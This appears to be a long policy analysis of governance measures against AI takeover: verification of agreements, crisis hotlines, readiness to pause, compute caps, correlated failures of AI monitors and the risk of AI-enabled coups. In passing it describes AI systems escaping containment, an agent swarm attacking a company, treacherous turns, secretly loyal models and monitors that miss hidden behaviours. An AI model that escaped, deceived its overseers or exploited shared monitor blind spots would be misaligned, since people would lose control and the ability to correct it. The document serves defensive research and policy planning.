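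Trust is not enough to prevent cheating if winning alone is worth more than mutual restraint. If mutual restraint is worth 3, winning alone is worth 4, and being caught cheating is worth 1, a state that is certain its rival will comply still gains by cheating unless it is likely enough to be caught. With a probability *p* of being caught, cheating is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p* on average, which is less than 3 only if *p* is above one third. If winning alone is worth 10, *p* has to be above about 78%.

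The speed of a secret project matters because *p* includes only detection that leaves enough time to respond. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of noticing the project each month, and the other state needs two months to respond. If the project takes a year to produce a decisive lead, inspectors have ten months to notice it in time, and *p* is 89%. If it takes three months, they have one month and *p* is 20%, which is too low to deter cheating in either example. If it takes two months or less, *p* is zero.

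False alarms can also destroy an agreement. If the chance of a false alarm is 2% each month, the chance of at least one in a year is about 22%. A state that receives an alarm needs a way to ask for an explanation before it starts racing, so verification works better alongside an emergency channel.

*America First* questions whether the United States needs an agreement at all, since coordination matters only if China could otherwise overtake it. A state that is far enough ahead can hold back alone and lose little until its lead runs out. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is probably many years behind, but the best Chinese open models are only months behind on cyber tasks. A lead of months could allow a short delay, but not years of restraint.

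### How ready the verification methods are

| Method | What it can show | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Where large data centres are | In use |
| Inspectors on site | Whether equipment and staff accounts match what the owner declared | Familiar from other industries, but requires access |
| Chip location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Feasible, but not yet required |
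| Rerunning samples of declared training | Whether the declared work was real | Research stage; needs a computer both sides trust |
| Metering built into chips | How much a chip has computed | No working prototype for governance; years from wide use |

Inspectors could catch a company that lies about what its chips are doing by rerunning samples of its training runs. The company saves regular snapshots during a run, and inspectors pick some of the intervals between snapshots at random and repeat the calculations. If the company misreported 5% of the intervals, 60 random samples have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would need to see code and data that companies guard closely, and to allow for small differences when different chips do the same calculation. They also couldn't use this method to check work on chips that the company hasn't declared.

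Gaps like these led the AI Futures Project to add the early crash programme to its scenario. It called the programme "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", after the American effort that accelerated Covid vaccines. An early start matters because hardware that takes years to develop and install won't be ready if governments need an agreement within months.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It argues that inspectors who can question employees and examine data centres by hand could make unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide. This is plausible for the largest runs, which need enormous buildings and a lot of power. But a cluster of 1,000 H100s, which can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, uses only a megawatt or two and could fit in an ordinary industrial building. Simple methods may therefore be enough to enforce a limit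 on giant training runs, but a limit on AI research would need the verification methods that aren't ready.

### Lessons from hotlines and arms control

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a long message from the Soviet leader took about twelve hours to reach Washington and be decoded. The next year, the two governments set up a direct link, which carried typed messages instead of speech to reduce the risk of misunderstanding. A 1971 agreement listed events each side had to report immediately, including any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. The AI channel still has no public list of this kind.

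A hotline is also useless if nobody answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. From 1988, centres in Washington and Moscow exchanged routine notices about missiles around the clock, so staff were used to the system and didn't need a leader's permission to reply. A channel for AI incidents could carry regular reports of minor ones for the same reason.

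Nuclear inspectors base their detection deadlines on how quickly a state could turn its material into a bomb. For material that is almost ready to use, the International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect a diversion within about a month. An AI agreement would need a similar deadline, but better algorithms could shorten the time a secret project needs, and inspectors might not know by how much.

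AI is harder to inspect than missiles. Inspectors can count launchers without learning how to build one, but someone checking a training run may see the methods that make it work. Private companies hold most of the evidence, so an American official can't warn Beijing about an AI's escape if the company hasn't reported it. An escaped AI might also imitate an official's voice or tamper with the hotline between the governments. The hotline therefore needs its own equipment, separate from ordinary networks, and the people at each end should already have met.

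### When there are only days to respond

In a takeover that lasts days, governments would have no time to negotiate. 青原 notes that agreeing on a single global technical standard often takes years. Coordination can help only if governments have already decided, and rehearsed, who will respond, which servers cloud companies will disconnect, and what their armed forces will not do until they know more.

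Even a well-rehearsed procedure starts only when someone reports a problem, and before a treacherous turn there may be nothing to report, so the first report might come too late. Coordination is more useful against a clumsy early escape, like the one in July, than against a system that has waited until nobody can stop it.

### When no incident triggers a call

A gradual takeover leaves years for talks, but it may never produce a crisis, and without one leaders have little reason to give the talks priority. Governments could use the time to agree on common statistics, such as the share of public decisions that officials still make. They could also agree to keep people in certain roles, which would ease the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

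Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) recommends building trust through less sensitive projects first, such as AI for climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Officials could learn to work together through these projects, but governments could also become more dependent on AI.

### When several powers compete

Coordination matters most in a multipolar scenario, because the danger comes from how the powers treat one another. In Critch's hypothetical flash war, a faulty warning system leads to a retaliatory strike. A promise to keep humans involved in launch decisions might not prevent it, since an officer with three minutes and false data could approve the strike. The promise is also hard to verify, because a weapon that waits for human approval may look identical to one that doesn't. A working hotline would let the officer's government ask the other side whether an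 attack was under way.

The production web scenario would require much broader agreement, since countries with strict rules lose business to those that loosen them. Existing arrangements are poorly suited to this. The US–China channel covers only two countries, and the UN covers nearly all of them but can't make them change their laws. Connecting every pair of states directly takes one line for two states but 45 for ten, so a shared centre would make more sense as more countries build powerful AI.

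### Whether talks do more harm than good

Talks can give governments an excuse to do nothing else. Bessent described the agreement on military AI as a major achievement of a trip on which Trump also promised to resist AI regulation. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved. Supporters can reply that the earthquake scientists also spent twenty years preparing for a treaty that might never have come, and that the treaty would have been much weaker without their work. The objection is still a good reason to judge a dialogue by its results. By early 2027, for example, outsiders could reasonably ask whether the two governments had agreed on which incidents to report and tested the line at night.

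Another worry is that cooperation will help a rival build more powerful AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) acknowledges that cooperation carries risks but finds that verification and shared protocols may be suitable areas for it. A test for dangerous biological knowledge is more sensitive, because it can reveal which knowledge matters. Rivals can share the test's general method and keep its questions secret. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that information would flow both ways, since future advances in AI testing may come from China, which also has years of experience registering and testing models.

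The Biological Weapons Convention offers the strongest historical support for the objection that agreements bind only the honest. The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it in 1972, then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. In the game, this corresponds to a *p* close to zero, where a state that wants to win alone has a strong incentive to cheat. Better verification would answer the objection, but it doesn't exist yet for small training runs and secret research. Until it does, the objection is a good argument against strict limits that one side might secretly break. It is a much weaker argument against a hotline, because a government that warns a rival about an escaped model gives up none of its own ability to develop AI.

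## Being ready to pause

A pause is a temporary halt to training more capable AI models, to using them, or both. Being ready to pause means that someone could order a halt at short notice and reasonably expect it to work. A government can prepare for a pause while it continues to develop AI, and people who think a pause would be a mistake today can still want the option.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls preparing to pause "building the brakes". Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses the term capability restraint for the ability to hold AI development back when safety requires it. Safety research takes time, even if AI does most of it, and people may have too little time before the next, more dangerous system. Some opponents of restraint accept that in some realistic cases humanity survives only by slowing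 down. Carlsmith writes that in those cases their position amounts to "our plan is to die". This is a good argument for wanting brakes, but it doesn't show that anyone can build brakes that work, and Carlsmith agrees that the hard questions are practical.

### Five things to have ready

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe an "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions governments would need to halt dangerous AI worldwide. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default if anyone builds it soon. They want a halt that could last decades, but because most of the world doesn't yet agree, they mainly ask for the ability to impose one.

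Decision-makers need an agreed trigger for stopping. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are confident that an aggressive slowdown should begin once companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about how much an aggressive slowdown would help now.

Someone also needs the legal authority to give the order. In 2025 Barnett and Scher listed as an open question whether a US president could halt AI development on a day's notice. Lifland and colleagues think the government could already require a pause with almost no preparation, although some versions may need a vote in Congress.

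One simple way to enforce a pause order is to make companies use all their computing power to serve customers. This leaves no chips for training better AI, while people keep the products they already have. Companies and states will also want evidence that their rivals have stopped, such as inspections and audited compute reports.

Finally, people need a plan for using the time they gain, including a way to decide when the pause ends. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which only stops progress, from "green-lighting", which also approves the next step once it is safe enough. Green-lighting is harder to organise internationally, because a body that judges whether a new model is safe may have to see its algorithms, which the member states would then share. Governments could start with a simple stop and settle the rest later, but they may have little time to do so if some AI development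 continues despite the stop.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed limits on pretraining loss that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider these limits good but weaker than other ways of slowing down, partly because companies could game the measure.

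### The value of the option

Preparation costs something even if nobody ever pauses. Let *p* be the chance that a pause proves warranted, *q* the chance that it then works, *L* the loss it avoids (after subtracting the cost of the pause itself) and *k* the cost of preparing. The net value of being ready is

*p* × *q* × *L* − *k*

In the invented example below, *p* is 0.2, *L* is 100 and *k* is 3.

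| Scenario | *q* | Calculation | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeover | 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 − 3 | −1 |
| Gradual takeover | 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.6 × 100 − 3 | 9 |
| Multipolar scenario | 0.3 | 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 − 3 | 3 |

The value of *q* is low in a fast takeover because the order to pause may come after the decisive progress has happened. It is higher in a gradual takeover, which leaves years to organise a response. In a multipolar scenario, several powers have to stop together, and each has to trust the others enough to hold back.

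Everything except *q* is the same in all three rows, so the claim that readiness is robust depends on *q*. With these numbers, preparing is worthwhile only if *q* is above 3/20, or 15%. All five preparations have to work for a pause to succeed. If each has an independent 90% chance of working, *q* is 59%. If each has a 63% chance, *q* is only 10%.

If the scenarios are equally likely, the average net value is about 3.7, so preparing is the better choice by expected value. But someone who wants a measure to do no harm in any scenario would reject it because its net value is −1 in one of them. Suppose a government could spend one more point on earlier triggers and rehearsals, which raise *q* in a fast takeover to 0.25 and change nothing elsewhere. The net values become 1, 8 and 2. The average is unchanged, but the net value is now positive in every scenario.

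### How governments could lose the option

The chance that a pause works also changes over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. It assumes an international agreement like the one Scher and colleagues proposed, identifies 15 pathways in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
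|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones | Cheating the monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new methods that need less training | Training spread over many small clusters; failed limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that runs and copies itself without people | | |
| Politics | | Society's dependence on AI; a more divided world | Company lobbying; states refusing inspections; weak enforcement |

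Developing a dangerous model is on the list even if the company never releases it, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Ordinary training puts copies on many chips and saves many snapshots. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can do enough AI research to produce a catastrophic successor. Companies have strong reasons to build such a model, and it may be less obviously dangerous than one that can design weapons.

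The pathways can make one another worse. For example, better algorithms matter more if governments have lost track of many chips, because a secret project can then do more with those chips.

Barnett warns that governments may not notice when they pass the point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or what a model will be able to do before a company trains it. The paper therefore recommends acting early:

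- find existing stocks of chips, and require new chips to confirm their location in order to work;
- keep advanced chipmaking in a few places;
- develop ways to tell whether chips are training a model or only running one;
- require developers to report capabilities, incidents and their stocks of chips;
- build trust with China, for example by exchanging the locations of large data centres.

Barnett considers these costs small compared with losing the option. Small buyers would bear more of them, though, because the paper also suggests limiting their direct chip purchases, which would force them to rent from cloud companies. The lack of a warning sign also weakens the case for readiness in one respect, because the point of no return for a fast takeover may already have passed unnoticed. Money spent on the option would then achieve nothing in that scenario.

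In a gradual takeover, *q* starts high and falls as people come to depend on AI. If it starts at 0.6 and drops by a fifth each year, it falls below the break-even value of 0.15 after a little more than six years. Halting training also leaves existing systems in the jobs they already do. To restore people's bargaining power, governments would have to limit AI's use as well, and that part of a pause becomes more expensive every year.

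### The slowdowns of 2026

On 18 August 2026, about a month after Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios reported. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

These pauses show that a leading company can interrupt its most valuable work when an incident alarms it. They tested only part of readiness, since OpenAI chose when to stop and resume, and no rival had to stop with it. After the August slowdown, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. In their July letter, the employees wanted tools for that kind of pacing.

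In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for slowing AI progress without halting it. He wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that a more capable swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment research.

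In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One is a speed limit on AI that improves AI, which would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

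The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time such measures would gain. The figures in the table come from Lifland and from Larsen and Dean.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work |
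| 60 to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months until the same two points |
| 15% cap on compute for improving capabilities | About a year until the intelligence explosion |

The six-week delay gains so little time because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even ten times the model's estimate would be only a month.

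Waiting periods have a similar weakness. Using the same model of AI progress, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. A 60-day wait would gain 126 days, well short of the year or two Amodei hoped for. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop, not just slow down.

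All these estimates depend on one group's model of how AI research speeds up, so they are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting dates. The group also finds that restricting which models may do AI research delays progress most if takeoff is fast. Few other measures in this debate work best when they are most needed. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can therefore accept the restriction while expecting it to slow progress only a little.

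### Moving compute away from AI research

Larsen and Dean's cap gains more time because it slows almost everything a company does to improve its models. In their example, compute reallocation cuts the share of a company's compute used to improve its models from 64% to 19%. The share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. The company keeps using its chips and can earn more from its existing models. A cap of 15% would cut the compute used to improve models by more than three quarters.

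In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, the LessWrong users elifland and romeo (2026) think it would be best to combine a cap on AI R&D compute, which works immediately, with a rule against using the newest models for AI research, which has more effect in the long run.

A fixed cap may still gain time at the wrong stage. Lifland and colleagues point out that most of the extra time would come while models are relatively weak. They say people need it most late in an intelligence explosion, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research. felipecalerof makes the same criticism of complete pauses in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* and prefers layered limits that change as AI improves. Governments would need good capability tests to know when to tighten these limits.

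### What builds up during a pause

Progress may not resume at the old speed when a pause ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple possibilities. If progress picks up where it left off, a one-year pause delays every later system by a year. If companies can quickly catch up to where they would have been, the pause delays only the first new systems, and progress right after it is unusually abrupt.

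An overhang is a stock of unused improvements. A software overhang consists of better methods that researchers have found but companies have not yet used to build stronger models. A compute overhang consists of chips that a company could suddenly switch to AI research.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines two risks in Plan A, the agreement that *AI 2040* recommends. Plan A pauses software progress from about 2030 while the world keeps building chips. Compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so a 100-fold increase would make it about 25 times faster. If the agreement broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks. In 2040 it could take less than a day. A country that broke the agreement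 could also start using every banned method at once.

How much this matters depends on the scenario. If a fast takeover was almost certain anyway, making it faster adds little risk. But if a shortage of compute would have kept progress slow, a failed pause could create the fast takeover that people wanted to avoid. A government that paused in response to a gradual danger would then be worse off, which the formula above doesn't account for.

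Plan A deals with the problem through a threat. The United States would put its data centres where China could destroy them, and China would do the same for the United States. Forethought doubts that either side would carry out the threat, since it would lose its own data centres in return. Forethought leans towards pausing the growth of compute first and letting software improve slowly, because adding chips later is much easier than destroying chips that people already depend on. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small ones that don't.

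### Delayed benefits and rivals who keep going

A pause would delay AI's benefits, including new medicines, as well as its dangers. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Supporters of a pause can reply that doctors and scientists would keep the AI they already have, as Barnett's plan allows, but better models and the discoveries only they could make would still come later. The stronger reply is that preparing for a pause delays none of these benefits. The delay would begin only if a government decided to pause, and by then it would probably know more about the danger.

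Amodei also opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China is four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the more important American advantage is AI compute, about nine times China's, which will increasingly provide more AI researchers and workers.

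These are good replies for a pause of some months, but not for the many years Lifland thinks are necessary. A long pause needs an agreement with China, and Forethought worries that Plan A would bring China close to the American level in chips and algorithms. If the agreement then collapsed, the United States would face a stronger rival than before.

### Who controls the brakes

Anyone who can stop AI development everywhere has enormous power and could exempt their own project. Carlsmith considers this one of the main ways restraint could do more harm than good. Barnett and Scher reply that several countries could control the off switch under a treaty that gives them all the same obligations, and that a single country racing to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. Even so, they rate their own plan's risk of locking in a bad regime as medium, the same rating they give today's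 light regulation. The switch would also need protection from hackers and from any misaligned AI that tried to turn off its competitors.

Similar worries apply when a company proposes the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Governments can reduce this problem by choosing rules that leave little room for favouritism. Lifland and colleagues point out that a compute limit applies equally to every frontier company, whereas an official who judges each company's risk could punish one the government dislikes.

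A pause could also come too early. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. An early pause that seems pointless could also turn the public against a later one.

The formula can include this danger. Let *f* be the chance that a government pauses when it shouldn't, and *C* the harm from doing so. The value of being ready then falls by (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*. In the first example, if *f* is 0.1 and *C* is 20, the net value falls by 1.6 points, to 7.4 in the gradual scenario, 1.4 in the multipolar one, and −2.6 in a fast takeover, where it was already negative.

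Lifland and colleagues answer that a government that waits for the ideal moment may miss it, because more dangerous systems may arrive while officials are still arguing about whether the moment has come. They recommend starting with trials, such as requiring companies to spend 5 to 20% of their compute on safety research and publish the results. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers a full pause a blunder but also wants governments to work out the details of a slowdown now. Leicht expects them to attempt one soon anyway and fears that without preparation they will adopt a flawed version.

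## Assumptions the measures share, and conflicts between them

A pause would rely on most of the other measures. A capability test or a company's report might trigger it, chip records would help inspectors check compliance, and good security would stop anyone from stealing a model and continuing to develop it. People who favour these measures usually recommend them as a set, hoping that some will work where others fail, which is reasonable only if the measures fail for different reasons.

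### Four assumptions behind eight measures

The table rates how much each measure depends on four assumptions.

| Measure | Time between warning and harm | A developer some state can reach | Officials able and willing to act | Institutions still run by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute governance | Some: rules apply before training, but take years to set up | High: inspectors have to find the chips | High: someone has to refuse licences | Some: whoever allocates chips has to answer to people |
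| Disclosure | High: reports arrive days or months later | High: a state can fine only companies within its reach | High: a report stops nothing by itself | High: people have to judge what they read |
| Capability tests | High: safeguards take time to prepare | High: if-then promises bind only those who make them | Some: a company can act on its own results | Some: managers have to be free to reject a useful model |
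| Interpretability | High: new models may need new tools | Some: anyone can scan an open model | Some: a company can act on its own results | Some: people have to understand the findings |
| Security and containment | Some: barriers work at once if they already exist | High: they protect only the developer's copies | Some: companies need help against states | Some: someone has to be willing to switch a system off |
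| Societal defences | Some: filters need no warning, but patches do | Low: they work whoever attacks | Some: governments have to pay for many of them | Some: manual fallback needs trained staff |
| International coordination | High: even a rehearsed response takes hours | High: a government has to know whose model it is | High: the other side has to respond | High: someone has to answer the call |
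| Readiness to pause | High: the order has to come before decisive progress | High: someone has to obey the order | High: someone has to give it | High: people have to be able to manage without the AI |

Six of the eight measures depend heavily on some state being able to reach the developer. If a dangerous open model is already running on thousands of private computers, all six become weaker. Societal defences depend least on the four assumptions, which makes them the best backup for the other measures. But apart from manual fallback, they do little against a gradual takeover, which involves no attack.

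Each scenario undermines a different assumption. A fast takeover leaves little time, a multipolar scenario puts some developers out of reach, and in a gradual takeover people run the institutions only in name. In any of these scenarios, officials could fail to act because they lack the authority, fear falling behind a rival, or never face an event that forces a decision.

A warning that builds gradually can also be a problem. Parikh, in *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, lists the conditions that five broad strategies need. Three of the strategies need AI to advance slowly enough for society to respond: a moratorium, a build-up of defences, and an international inspection regime. But a moratorium also needs progress fast enough to alarm people, who might otherwise get used to each small step and never decide to stop.

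### How one shared weakness changes the odds

Suppose that any one of five safeguards could prevent a catastrophe, and that each fails 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all five fail in 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, of cases. If there is also a 10% chance of a condition that defeats all five, such as a takeover too fast for anyone to respond, the chance that they all fail rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00032, or about 10%, roughly 300 times as high.

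| Change to the five safeguards | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| None | 10.03% |
| Halve each safeguard's own failure rate, to 10% | 10.00% |
| Add another safeguard of the same kind | 10.01% |
| Halve the chance of the shared condition, to 5% | 5.03% |
| Add a safeguard that fails half the time but doesn't depend on the shared condition | 5.01% |

When existing safeguards share a weakness, improving them adds almost no protection. Adding a mediocre safeguard that fails for different reasons helps far more than adding a good one with the same weakness.

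These figures are also optimistic, because many real measures work only in combination. If one fails, the whole set fails, as with the five preparations for a pause. A list of five measures may therefore provide only one layer of protection.

### Research on shared failures

Defence in depth is the engineering term for using several backup protections. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether it works for alignment by comparing seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability or models that learn to deceive early in training.

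The three cheapest techniques all train a model on feedback from people or other models, and they share almost all of their weaknesses. Two techniques with fewer weaknesses would cost much more or produce less capable AI, so companies in a race have reason to avoid them. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously.

Dung and Mai found one promising pair of measures, debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, which could expose a deceptive model but fails if the two systems collude. Representation engineering, which includes steering, isn't affected by collusion but might fail if a model became deceptive early. Together, the two measures cover every condition on the list except dangerous generalisation. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and nobody has shown that debate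 works in a frontier model.

Shared failure is better measured among AI systems that check other AI systems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item.

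Kohli converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. A panel of *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ* counts as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) votes. For the nine judges here, that is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never have been wrong together. A company that used nine AI monitors could easily mistake their agreement for strong evidence of safety.

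Checking pairs of safeguards for overlapping failures can underestimate how often all the safeguards fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed the same 5.2% of maths problems. A statistical model fitted to the overlap in failures between every pair predicted only 2.3%. The finding rests on 17 problems, but it suggests that something made those problems hard for every model.

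Better models may not solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models for *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the average correlation between the errors of three companies' models at 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Officials in several countries could consult different AI systems in an emergency and all make the same mistake. These studies used ordinary questions and mostly older models, so they don't show how often monitors would miss the same act of sabotage.

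The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident shows how a shared weakness can defeat physical safeguards. Gil's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi* explains that the reactors shut down correctly after the earthquake. The tsunami then flooded the diesel generators, some of the backup batteries and the instruments that operators needed to see what was happening. Three reactors melted down. The safeguards were nominally separate, but they all depended on the water staying out. SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report*, a summary from a British pro-nuclear group, includes the recommendation that layers of protection be independent and different enough that no single hazard threatens them all.

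### Secrecy against outside scrutiny

Good security limits who can see a model and the methods behind it, but outside evaluators need to see both. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October 2026 review are an example of this conflict.

That month OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material with other companies. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

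Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. But if other employees don't know where the limit is, the dispute could make them share less with evaluators than the rules allow.

The conflict between transparency and security is most serious in a fast takeover, because the evidence is inside one company when its model is most worth stealing. It also matters in a multipolar scenario, where fear of spies gives each side a reason to keep out the inspectors who could reassure the other. It matters less in a gradual takeover, where the evidence is statistics on jobs and public decisions, which don't help anyone build a model.

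Companies could ease the conflict by having evaluators work inside their secure facilities and publish conclusions without the methods. The added risk of leaks may be small. If each of 1,000 employees has a 0.5% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, the company can expect five leaks that year, and ten equally trustworthy inspectors would raise that to 5.05. Companies and evaluators also need written rules, agreed before an incident, on what staff may share. A regulator with access to the unredacted evidence could settle disputes over what to withhold.

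### Central control and the danger of a coup

Several measures would give a few people more control over AI. Barnett's plan moves chips into monitored data centres, strong security reduces the number of people with access to the weights, and an off switch needs someone to operate it. These measures make it harder for an AI or a criminal to act unnoticed, but they could help the people in charge seize power.

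A coup has usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI could replace those people. A leader could also train AI systems to be secretly loyal to a small group while appearing to serve the public. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes their warning that a few compromised systems could be the source of an entire AI workforce, and that the leaders of AI projects are the greatest danger. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives the example of an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to their company's next system before anyone outside knows what it can do.

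This conflict matters most in a fast takeover, when a few people may control a system that nobody else can match. In a gradual takeover, the danger grows as the army and police come to rely on AI. Spreading powerful AI more widely would make a coup by one group harder, but it would bring the world closer to a multipolar scenario and make misuse harder to prevent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrating powerful AI nor spreading it is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can hold those in charge to account and challenge their decisions.

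The obvious remedy is to divide control, but the division has to be real. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that it helps only if no single coalition can disable every way of restoring civilian control. Suppose a country has three ways to stop a coup:

- a court orders a cloud company to cut off the plotters' AI;
- the legislature tells the army to intervene, using systems that the same cloud company runs;
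- election officials organise a new vote on that company's servers.

Many institutions are involved, but the cloud company alone can block all three routes. To test an arrangement like this, planners can look for the smallest group of organisations that could together block every route. The larger that group is, the safer the arrangement, because more people would have to join the plot.

Outside auditors could also check government and company systems for secret loyalties. But these audits may be unreliable, since the investigator in AuditBench often missed hidden behaviours even with the best tools. Keeping people in key military and police roles would be a safeguard that doesn't depend on audits.

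### Holding back while rivals continue

A country that slows its own AI development may reduce the risk from its own systems but lose ground to rivals. How much it loses depends on how the pace of progress changes. Forethought points out that if growth keeps accelerating, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger, even when everyone follows the same growth path.

For example, suppose the leader's capability after *t* months is 1/(12 − *t*), and a rival one month behind has 1/(13 − *t*). At the start, the leader is 8% ahead. After 11 months it is 100% ahead, although the rival is still one month behind. With exponential growth, the percentage gap would have stayed constant. The formula can't hold until month 12, when the leader's capability would become infinite, but it shows why a month's delay could seem unacceptable late in an intelligence explosion.

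The conflict is therefore sharpest when progress is fast and several powers are closely matched. In a fast takeover, a company that is far ahead may have more room to slow down. In a gradual takeover, a country that limits AI at work may lose business to other countries year after year, but it has time to change course.

A large lead can make it safer for a country to hold back alone, but it can also make an agreement harder to reach. Parikh's conditions for one country to dominate AI development safely include a large lead or AI that is easy to control. But the plans for shared standards and joint development both require that no uncooperative country be far ahead, since such a country would have less reason to join.

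Governments could start with short delays that fit within their lead, and extend them only while inspectors confirm that rivals are also holding back. Better security for model weights would help a government keep its lead during a delay by preventing rivals from copying the paused model. But it could make inspections harder, so countries would need to agree on access for inspectors before the security measures were complete.

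### False assurance or a first step

A modest measure can make people feel safe enough to stop asking for a stronger one. Gil quotes the IAEA's finding that many people in Japan considered an accident on the scale of Fukushima "simply unthinkable". Operators accepted this assumption and regulators did not challenge it, so the country was poorly prepared.

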